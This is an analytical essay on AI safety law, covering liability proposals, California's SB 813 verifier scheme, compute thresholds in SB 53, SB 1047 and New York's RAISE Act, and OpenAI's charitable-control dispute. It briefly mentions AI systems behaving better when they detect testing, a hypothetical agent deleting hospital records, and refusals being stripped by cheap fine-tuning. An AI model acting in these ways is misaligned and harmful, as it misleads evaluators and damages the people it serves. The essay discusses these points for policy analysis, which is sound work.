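An economist could have proposed charging companies for the risks they impose. Weil's legal training helped him see that courts could do this through punitive damages, which existing rules stood in the way, and which of those rules courts could change without a statute. It also made him open about the obstacles. He raised the problem with wrongful-death damages himself, and he told Filan that legislatures seldom do what he is asking of them.

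Weil acknowledged that he could not supply the inputs to his formula. In his forum article he asked technical researchers to develop them and offered to help them find funding. He suggested two sets of tests for each way a system might cause a catastrophe. The first would estimate whether the system is capable of it and the second, if so, how likely it is to try. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since testers will always miss some possibilities.

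The second kind of test is harder. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The runs also have to resemble real use, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than usual. Measuring the link between small accidents and large ones is harder still, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to compare with the small ones.

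In February 2026, when Harvard College advertised a talk by Weil, he was still presenting strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages as one framework. Legislators have drafted only strict liability into bills. It is also the only one of the three that a court could apply without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

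## Independent AI verifiers: Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets and California's SB 813

Liability applies only after something has gone wrong. In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets as a way to check companies beforehand. The government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private firms to see that they do. Every AI company would have to hire one of the licensed firms and follow its rules. The firms would compete for clients, and the government could withdraw a firm's license if it did the job badly.

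The appeal is that officials don't have to write technical rules, which they do slowly and often without the right staff. A private regulator can match what AI companies pay engineers and change its tests when the models change. Elected governments still decide how much risk the public should bear, which is properly their decision.

### One company's year

Suppose a government requires that no model have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious incident, and licenses three private regulators. In January a company that sells a general-purpose model signs with one of them for $5 million. The contract gives the regulator's engineers access to the model and its safety records, and the company promises not to release a new version without their approval.

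In April the company finishes a new version. The private regulator's testers spend six weeks trying to make it help with cyberattacks. They find a way around its safeguards and approve the release after the company fixes it. In July a customer's AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, and the regulator orders changes to how the company monitors agents, again without involving any government official.

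In October the government inspects the regulator. Officials repeat some of its tests and find that it approved two other clients' models without testing them. They revoke its license, and the company, which did nothing wrong, has to hire another regulator or stop selling its model.

### The race to lenient regulators

Critics fear that the October inspection would seldom catch anyone. If each week of delay costs the company $5 million, a rival regulator that approves models in one week instead of six saves it $25 million per release, five times the annual fee. Managers who believe their model is safe anyway, as most do, could switch without being reckless.

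Leniency is just as tempting for the regulator. If it attracts ten more clients and the regulator makes $2 million a year from each, the regulator gains $20 million a year. If its license is worth $100 million, leniency is profitable as long as the chance of losing the license is below 20% a year.

If the government relied on outcomes alone and withdrew the firm's license after the first serious incident, leniency would still be profitable. Even if all 15 clients' models were ten times as dangerous as the law allowed, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, the probability of any incident that year would be about 14%. One incident could also be bad luck, so a careful official would hesitate to close the firm over it.

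Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities also chose and paid the firms that rated them. In a regulatory market, a licensing authority can close down the private regulators, a power that officials largely lacked over the rating agencies. But this safeguard works only if officials inspect the regulators' methods as well as their records, and the government would need some engineers to do that, even though the scheme was supposed to spare it from hiring them.

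### From Fathom to Senator McNerney

California's Senate Bill 813 resembles this proposal. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it started in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models.

The bill's sponsor, meaning the outside group that promoted it in the legislature, was Fathom, an organization headed by Andrew Freedman. Fathom told legislative staff that probably only a handful of entities, including itself, could qualify as certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom was therefore asking the state to create a market in which it hoped to be one of the few sellers. That doesn't make the idea bad, but it is a reason to read Fathom's claims for it with some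 care.

The documents trace the bill to Fathom, but the only link from Fathom to Hadfield and Clark is that their designs are similar. In both, private bodies compete for clients under a license the state can revoke. But in its argument to senators, printed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom explained the model by citing accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, the green-building certificate. People in such a small field have probably read one another's work, but that isn't evidence of who influenced whom.

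Hadfield and Clark would require companies to hire a regulator, whereas certification under SB 813 was always voluntary. The bill's drafters therefore had to offer companies a reason to seek it.

### Immunity as the reward

Under the March 2025 text of SB 813, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. The reward for certification would be a complete defense in court if the certified model later injured someone or damaged property, unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

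The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called this defense "near total immunity." In their example, a developer gets its driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family couldn't sue either company, because the defense protected everyone who used a certified model, even if they were careless. The only penalty would be the certifier losing its designation.

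This would have given companies even more reason to choose lenient regulators. A company that chose an easy certifier would have avoided both weeks of delay and the lawsuits that Weil relies on to make developers careful. Committee staff expected certifiers competing for business to lower their standards, and fleet owners to avoid investigating certified products so that nobody could prove the owners had meant any harm.

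SB 813's safeguards were weak. Each certifier would audit its own independence, and the attorney general could accept or reject a certifier's plan but not change it. Several groups doubted that the attorney general's office had the resources or technical knowledge to judge the plans.

Trial lawyers and advocacy groups opposed SB 813, as did business groups, for different reasons. Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, so a developer with a meaningful certificate didn't need immunity. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute described a scenario in which an armed drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane and its certified developer owed nothing. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted definitions of terms such as "heightened care" and a more technically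 expert agency than the attorney general's office. TechNet, which represents technology companies, preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption: a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. This was a much smaller reward, because people who sue for negligence already have to prove carelessness, and the presumption would have changed few cases. The committee approved the amended bill 10–0, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it in May 2025.

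### What survived to September 2026

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, and legislators rewrote it several more times. The table shows how the reward changed. Participation was voluntary in every version.

| Text | Who would approve the verifiers | What a company got in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Presumption of reasonable care |
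| January 2026 | New state commission | Nothing |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case |

The January text renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and dropped the presumption. The Senate's floor analysis doesn't explain why, and its cost estimate still includes court cases about the presumption. The most likely reason for dropping it is the opposition to protecting developers from lawsuits, the most serious objection in the committee's analysis.

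The January text came closest to regulating outcomes in requiring each applicant to propose a definition of acceptable risk, measurable targets and a method for checking whether a model met them. The commission could approve or reject the plan but not alter it, so the private verifier would have chosen the level of acceptable risk. Hadfield and Clark would leave that choice to the government. Without protection from lawsuits, there was also little reason to sign up, and TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives".

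In June McNerney replaced this with a seven-member commission that would write two levels of voluntary standards, one for meeting state law and a higher one for good practice beyond it. Ordinary auditors would apply the first and IVOs the second. Three objections followed:

- The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and everything else.
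- The state's Department of Technology complained of overlap with its work under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.
- The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the likely cost at tens of millions of dollars.

The bill no longer included the commission by 24 August. The Senate's final analysis mentions only that the Assembly had "recast the responsibilities" of the agency and the verifiers. Cost was probably the main reason, since the estimate had come out less than three weeks earlier. The Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on 30 August, the Senate agreed 37–0 the same day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

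#### What the law requires

The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

No company has to hire an IVO, and ignoring a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. If someone sues over harm, an audit performed to a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant evidence. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do something similar without any bill. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reasonably objects that the law never defines those standards. The working groups are to help with "the identification of standards", but no clause directs the agency to adopt any.

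Legislators made a late change to the rule on independence. The text of 24 August barred an IVO from any financial dependence on the company it assessed. Two days later they let the company pay market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. Somebody has to pay for the work, and the new rule blocks the crudest form of corruption. But a verifier that earns half its income from one developer still has a good reason to keep that developer happy, so an Assembly analysis goes too far in describing IVOs under the final text as "financially independent". The agency must consider whether money affects an applicant's judgment, and the IVOs' independence will depend largely on how strictly it writes the criteria.

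*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation and says it carries out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel. SB 813 may be the first law to set up state designation of verifiers, but Illinois had already enacted a more demanding law. The company in the example above could operate in California for all of 2028 without hiring a verifier.

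### The auditor registry and the shortage of auditors

SB 813 had a companion, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which would create a state registry where companies could find an AI auditor when a law required an audit. According to Anthropic's letter in support of SB 813, an auditor checks whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires, while an IVO tests the model itself. For example, an auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan for preventing the model from helping with biological weapons, and an IVO would ask the model for that help and see what it produced.

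In June and July, SB 813 was written to take effect only if AB 1405 became law. AB 1405 was then in the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, which holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides which to release. Legislators removed the condition in August. The final text still refers in one place to IVOs that "register with the agency", although the law now has them apply for designation.

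The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) helps explain the case for such a modest law. Early drafts of SB 53 and several bills on chatbots and medical AI had required independent audits, but none of those requirements became law. Committee staff thought this was because nobody had settled who could be an auditor or what standards auditors should apply. As evidence, they cited a letter from business groups that described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent".

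Two of the groups that signed that letter, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, then opposed the July version of SB 813, which would have set such standards. Their position is largely consistent, because they wanted national or international standards rather than special Californian ones. But a legislator who waits for those cannot require audits in the meantime. If the agency meets its deadline, SB 813 at least makes it harder to dismiss the next audit bill on the ground that nobody is qualified to do the audits.

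### Mandatory checks in Illinois and Congress

Illinois went further with SB 315, a different bill from the liability measure OpenAI supported there. Developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to the necessary records, and the company publishes a summary of the findings. Because the audit covers compliance, a company could do well by faithfully following an undemanding plan. Illinois also expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for AI.

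The proposal most similar to regulatory markets is a federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could revoke their licenses, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance and judge whether the developer's safety plan was adequate. Illinois leaves out the second task, which needs the most technical skill.

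Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia has passed a law to study the subject, and TechNet's letter to the Assembly mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut.

### A judge in place of a licensing agency

Anthropic supported SB 813 but wanted binding rules as well. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that government should be able to block the release of unsafe models. The company's policy framework of the same month would require developers to hire an independent evaluator with access to their best models and unredacted risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review and say where it disagreed with the company.

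Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026, evaluators would report dangers and a federal judge would decide whether to block a release. This addresses one weakness of regulatory markets, where the firm that tests a model has the final say on whether the company may sell it. But an evaluator that depends on the company's fees might still not report a danger, and the judge would then be unable to act on it.

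Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private engineers assess AI models, and government officials oversee those engineers. Under SB 813, a company may ask an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess its model. A state agency oversees the IVO, and a court may later hear about the audit if somebody sues.

An agency lawyer can check much of an IVO's application, including whether the contract ties payment to the result, who sits on the board, and whether the applicant hid a conflict of interest. But she also has to assess the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" that the applicant proposes to use. If the applicant tests for biological risk with multiple-choice questions about viruses, she would need to know whether a high score means that a model can help an amateur in a laboratory, and she wouldn't learn that from legal training. The engineers in the working groups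 might know, but some will work for the companies that the IVOs would assess.

A federal judge would face harder questions with less time. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with breaking into a power company's network. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once, though the developer's lawyer will call the evaluator's figure an excellent result. The judge would need to ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the developer noticed, and whether the model's answers would contain anything the attacker couldn't find online.

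She would also need a standard of proof that suits rare disasters. In most civil cases, the party bringing the claim must show that it is more likely true than not. If a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 500 deaths, but a judge who asked whether the attack was more likely than not would have to allow the release. Legislators could avoid this by forbidding releases above a stated level of risk, such as 1 in 1,000. The judge would then have to decide whether the evidence showed that the risk exceeded that limit, and evaluators have trouble measuring risks that small.

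Courts do have advantages. Each side can question the other's experts, and the judge publishes her reasons and doesn't depend on either party for her next contract. Judges in patent and drug cases already rule on science they never studied, and they can appoint their own experts, though they seldom do. But the experts in those cases usually share methods that their profession accepts, while experts on AI risk still disagree about how to test for it.

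### Rules for the verifiers and tests for the models

The most useful legal work on SB 813 may have come from the Judiciary Committee's staff, who aren't specialists in AI risk. They showed, with a case any senator could follow, that an apparently modest clause about certification would remove the incentive to be careful. Later drafters wrote the rule on fees, the grounds for suspending a verifier, and a clause that lets courts consider an audit without being bound by it. These are ordinary tools of institutional design, but an engineer designing a system for testing models would probably have left some of them out. Hadfield and Clark's main contribution is also institutional design, since they separated the choice of how much risk to accept from the job of measuring it.

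Safety testing is still largely an unsolved problem. If a test fails to get dangerous help from a model, the testers may just not have tried hard enough, so an IVO needs some way to show how hard it tried. If IVOs use different tests, officials can't compare their results, which makes a lenient IVO hard to spot. Developers also keep changing their models after release. The January text called for each applicant to set "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification", but the final law omits this. If a week of retraining makes a model slightly better at writing code, engineers have no agreed way yet to decide whether last month's safety tests still apply.

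## Writing the definition of a regulated model

Retraining also causes trouble earlier, when legislators write the law. A law on frontier models has to state which models it covers, but engineers may change a model several times between the first training run and the version that customers use. Drafting the definition takes the knowledge of both lawyers, who can predict how a company's counsel will try to read it, and engineers, who can predict what their colleagues will build next.

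### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, worked out the legal half. Jonas Schuett, one of the four founders of the Legal Priorities Project, had noticed that scholars criticized one another's definitions of AI without explaining where their standards came from. He derived six requirements from European and American law:

- A definition must not be over-inclusive. A safety law that caught chess programs would offend the EU's principle of proportionality, which limits EU action to what its aims require.
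- It must not be under-inclusive either, because a law that misses the dangerous systems doesn't work.
- It must be precise. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.
- People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it, at least in principle.
- It should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they usually have.
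- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

A court might strike down a law for being disproportionate or vague, whereas practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice. Some of these requirements conflict. Clarity can come at the expense of flexibility, since a threshold of "10^26 operations" is clear but could be obsolete in two years, while the phrase "dangerous AI" won't go out of date but doesn't specify what it covers.

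Schuett concluded that no existing definition of "artificial intelligence" was good enough. Most covered game-playing programs, and a definition that required a system to achieve its goals would leave out a self-driving car that couldn't recognize pedestrians. He advised legislators to drop the term and define a law's scope by the sources of risk: how engineers made a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. Each is crude by itself. The ability to move physical objects, for example, is common to vending machines and industrial robots. He therefore recommended combining them, so that a law might cover police use of facial recognition systems based on a particular machine learning method.

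He was less convincing on more advanced systems. He doubted that anyone could define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, and suggested using "recursive self-improvement" instead, meaning an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively. A chess program that improves by playing against itself has that ability, a problem an engineer would probably have caught in a draft.

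### The tests in five laws

Legislators chose training compute, which isn't among Schuett's examples of risk factors. It suits a statute well because developers budget for it before training starts, so they can find out early whether a law will apply. Models also differ in compute by orders of magnitude, which leaves little room for dispute about which ones a law covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call training compute by far the most common metric in existing AI policy.

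| Law | Compute test | Money test | Other route to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10^26 operations | None | 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | The regulator can designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million |
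| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million brings extra duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | None |

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill's text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, is an example of Schuett's combined approach. The bill defines "artificial intelligence model" broadly enough to include a spam filter. It then narrows its scope to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and narrows it again to those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

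Every element added to the definition can also exclude a dangerous model. If a company spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a model that handled only genetic sequences, the model would fail the tests of breadth and generality, and SB 53 would not cover it. Yet help with biological weapons comes first in the statute's list of catastrophic risks. The 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for such models, but California's drafters didn't copy it.

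The revenue test divides developers into two groups. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, but a company earning $500 million or less a year has to include only basic details, such as its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Companies earning more must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments. A start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors and earned $100 million last year would face only the lighter requirements, whatever its model could do.

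New York's definition initially differed from California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The new definitions, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), match California's almost word for word. Legislators also replaced a compute-spending test for identifying large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies operating in both states benefit from having one definition to follow, but any gap in California's definition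 now exists in New York too.

### One model in three versions

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. It then uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Finally, it uses 8 × 10^24 operations on distillation, which trains a much smaller model to imitate the large one's answers. If 10^18 operations cost $1, the three stages cost $60 million, $50 million and $8 million.

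| Test | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | No | Only if later training counts | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not by its own compute, though the regulator could designate it |
| SB 1047 | No | Only if later training counts | No |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No | Only if later training counts | Yes, if the large model was covered |
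| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | Yes | Probably not |

SB 1047 shows the problem with the middle column. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a model could qualify if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if someone fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25. If a court treated the reinforcement learning as part of training, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations and $110 million, and the bill would apply. If the court treated it as fine-tuning, as the company's lawyers would have seriously argued, the bill would not apply, because the starting model was never covered.

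SB 53 removes the ambiguity by counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company also becomes a frontier developer if it "intends to use" enough compute, so this one would count from the start of pretraining if it already planned the later stage. Good drafting like this depends on knowing how companies now build models. The company could still stop the reinforcement learning at 3.9 × 10^25, finish with a total of 9.9 × 10^25, and stay outside every American test in the table with a model hardly any weaker.

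The distilled model is a harder case. A lawyer for the state might call distillation a "material modification" of the large model. But the engineers have trained a separate network and left the large one as it was, so the company would probably win. If the small model caused a serious incident, the company would not have to report it, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

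The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a clause for models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" whose compute cost more than $5 million, which would have covered the $8 million model but not one distilled for $4 million. It was the only American provision in the table that addressed distillation, and legislators dropped it when they adopted California's definitions.

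### Whether compute measures the right thing

Engineers object on more basic grounds, because they keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If each year's methods needed a third of the operations of the year before, a model that took 10^26 operations this year could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25, and a fixed threshold would miss the newer model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A law with its threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

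A threshold based on training compute also leaves out reasoning at run time. Many models now give better answers if they spend more computing on each question, so a developer could let a model work a hundred times longer on a problem without changing the training compute that the statute counts. Bommasani and colleagues add that image, video and text models use very different amounts of compute, and that training compute doesn't indicate how many people will use a model or for what.

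In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of LawAI accept most of this but still defend the threshold. They reply that if two models use the same amount of computing on a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better, so training compute still tracks ability. They also think the threshold is hard to cheat. Their main answer, though, is that compute works as a first filter. The law uses a test that is easy to apply to pick out a few models, then evaluates what those models can do. Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power who has also written on thresholds with LawAI's director, makes much the same case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). He and his co-author argue that compute identifies potentially risky models and triggers closer scrutiny but is "not sufficient" for regulation. They call the debate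 over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", since a regulator can use both, and suggest research on effective compute, which adjusts the count for better algorithms.

The reply works well against the charge of over-inclusiveness. Suppose the threshold selects 20 models a year and closer tests find five of them dangerous. The developers of the other fifteen have paid for tests they didn't need, which is a tolerable cost. The reply is much weaker if a sixth dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody will test it. This is the case with the distilled model in the example, and better tests at the second stage would not help.

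The filter also needs a second stage. California requires one only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must decide for themselves which capabilities would make a model a catastrophic risk, then check whether their models have them.

The federal government has tried basing its definition on capability. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that a classified benchmark of hacking ability would be used to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Under the text published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Developers can volunteer unfinished models for assessment.

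This test tracks one danger much better than counting operations does, and it would cover a distilled model that hacks well, even if the model is small. It is otherwise poor by Schuett's standards. A company can't apply a secret test to itself, and it can't know the result before it has built the model. That is acceptable while the scheme is voluntary, but a statute with penalties would need a public test. The test would also miss a model that was excellent at virology but bad at hacking.

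### California's working group

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, heads the Carnegie Endowment. Engineers and legal scholars, including Gillian Hadfield and Peter Salib, reviewed their draft. The group published the draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 comments.

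Arnold and Bernardo's comments, dated 8 April, were among them. They wrote in their own names and stated that the views weren't the institute's. They approved of the draft's general approach and asked for five changes:

- more emphasis on updating thresholds, which they thought would otherwise go out of date by default
- advice on how to let an agency update a definition without surprising companies or expanding its own power
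- other ways to narrow a law, such as exemptions and lighter duties for small firms
- a recommendation to pair compute with tests of capability
- four more criteria for judging a threshold: how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how well it adapts

The most distinctively legal advice concerns how agencies may update the definition. Legislators hesitate to let officials rewrite it because a law about mass casualties might end up regulating ordinary chatbots. Arnold and Bernardo suggested a purpose clause limiting updates to the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named risk. A company could then challenge an update that exceeded those limits. They also suggested fixed review dates and a duty to consult experts. In a separate comment to the group, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't make companies careful unless they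 can also be sued.

In their case for updating, they mistakenly wrote that the final SB 1047 allowed no updates to its scope except an adjustment for inflation. Inside Global Tech reported that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from January 2027, and that only the cost threshold was limited to inflation adjustments.

The final report came out in June. The working group writes that, in the section on thresholds, it strengthened its critique of relying only on training compute, put more emphasis on updating the thresholds, and added discussion of distillation, algorithmic efficiency and modified models. Its recommendation is now that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an initial filter.

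It is unclear how much of this came from LawAI, because the group summarized the comments without naming anyone. LawAI reports that it recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the result. Many other commenters also asked for thresholds that adapt. Some commenters defended compute, while others wanted the group to dismiss it more firmly. The group moved towards the critics of compute, which was not the direction Arnold and Bernardo had pushed. The final report still highlights three criteria for a threshold and does not include the four they proposed.

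The group recommended asking how early a developer can tell whether a threshold applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those three criteria became part of California law in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider how early and how simply a company can determine its status and whether others can check. The wording is too close for coincidence, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations.

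Verification matters because a law can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that led to widespread "null compliance" for this reason.

The legislators did not follow all of the group's advice. The group had advised against using compute alone, but SB 53 uses only compute to decide which foundation models count as frontier models. The group had also cautioned against generic tests of a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, but SB 53 uses revenue to decide which developers have its most important duties. The legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require another law.

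SB 53's definition is harder to update than the one in SB 1047, the vetoed bill, which would have let an agency change the compute figure. Under SB 53 the department can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it. This protects companies from an overreaching agency, but legislators may take a year to act, and developers can change their training methods much faster. The department must also consider thresholds in federal guidance, and it would have trouble copying a classified threshold into a public statute.

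### Wording that misdescribed the technology

SB 1047 also shows the problem with writing about a model as if it were an ordinary machine. The bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before it began to train a covered model, according to the official summary reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov. Newsom approval* (2024). That requirement makes sense for a model that runs only on the company's own servers, but if a developer publishes the weights, it can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. People who build open models objected that an early version of the duty might be impossible to meet.

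Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the definition so that a full shutdown meant stopping training and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. This was more accurate, since a developer cannot recall a published model. But it also let a company comply by publishing its weights and then shutting down only its own servers, while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

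The drafters needed more attempts to cover fine-tuned copies. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill treated a model as having a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning. The committee's list of harms included mass-casualty weapons and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks. A developer can test for changes it expects but not for everything others might later teach its model, so its duties would have depended partly on other people's future work.

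The drafters responded by assigning responsibility according to compute. Under the July 2024 version of the bill in Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations still counted as a version of the original model. Above that amount, the copy became a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it became its developer. The final text added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the $1 price in the earlier example, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the condition would have mattered only after prices fell by two-thirds.

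This was a sensible way to divide responsibility, because a company that spends $30 million on changing a model can afford to test the result. But it was a poor measure of danger, because a person can often remove a model's refusals with a tiny amount of extra training, far below 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would still have been responsible for that copy.

Even specialists had trouble describing the rule. Inside Global Tech's summary of the final bill reversed the fine-tuning threshold, defining modified versions as copies fine-tuned with *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations. This is almost certainly a slip, since the bill treated those copies as new models. The summary's definition would also have left copies fine-tuned with less compute, by far the most common kind, in neither category.

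Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* contains a larger error. It claims that no current foundation model meets SB 53's threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than the threshold, to train Grok 3, which was released seven months before Newsom signed the law.

People with technical training make the opposite kind of mistake. Bommasani and colleagues, several of them computer scientists, describe SB 1047 as an alternative to compute thresholds because it used training cost. In a single sentence, the bill required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

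## Litigators and the AI companies

Litigators, unlike legislators, have to work with the law as it stands. Since 2024 they have used two old branches of law against AI companies, charity law to contest OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure and product liability law to sue chatbot companies over the deaths of users.

### OpenAI and its charitable purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. A charity's directors must use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. It has no shareholders who could sue if they don't, and the people harmed may not be identifiable yet, like the future patients of a children's hospital. Letting any member of the public sue would expose every charity to endless lawsuits, so enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation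 based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say over its plans.

Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. In April 2025 more than 30 people signed an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), asking the attorneys general to intervene. They pointed out that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits humanity. A company could build AGI without achieving that purpose. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the signatories included legal scholars, former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

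When a charity sells an asset, regulators usually ask whether it received a fair price. The signatories' best legal argument was that "no sale price can compensate for loss of control", as quoted by NBC DFW. If the nonprofit relies on control to pursue its purpose, $100 billion to spend on schools would not replace the power to stop a dangerous release.

That argument depends on the claim that control over the company matters for safety. Lawyers can't establish that, so former employees and computer scientists had to vouch for it. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed.

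On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Lawfare quotes the company as saying it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders. The campaigners were only partly satisfied. OpenAI had published few details, so in Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) they examined what the new plan would mean under Delaware's default rules. The business was to become a public benefit corporation, whose directors, unlike a nonprofit's, have shareholders' financial interests to balance against a stated public benefit.

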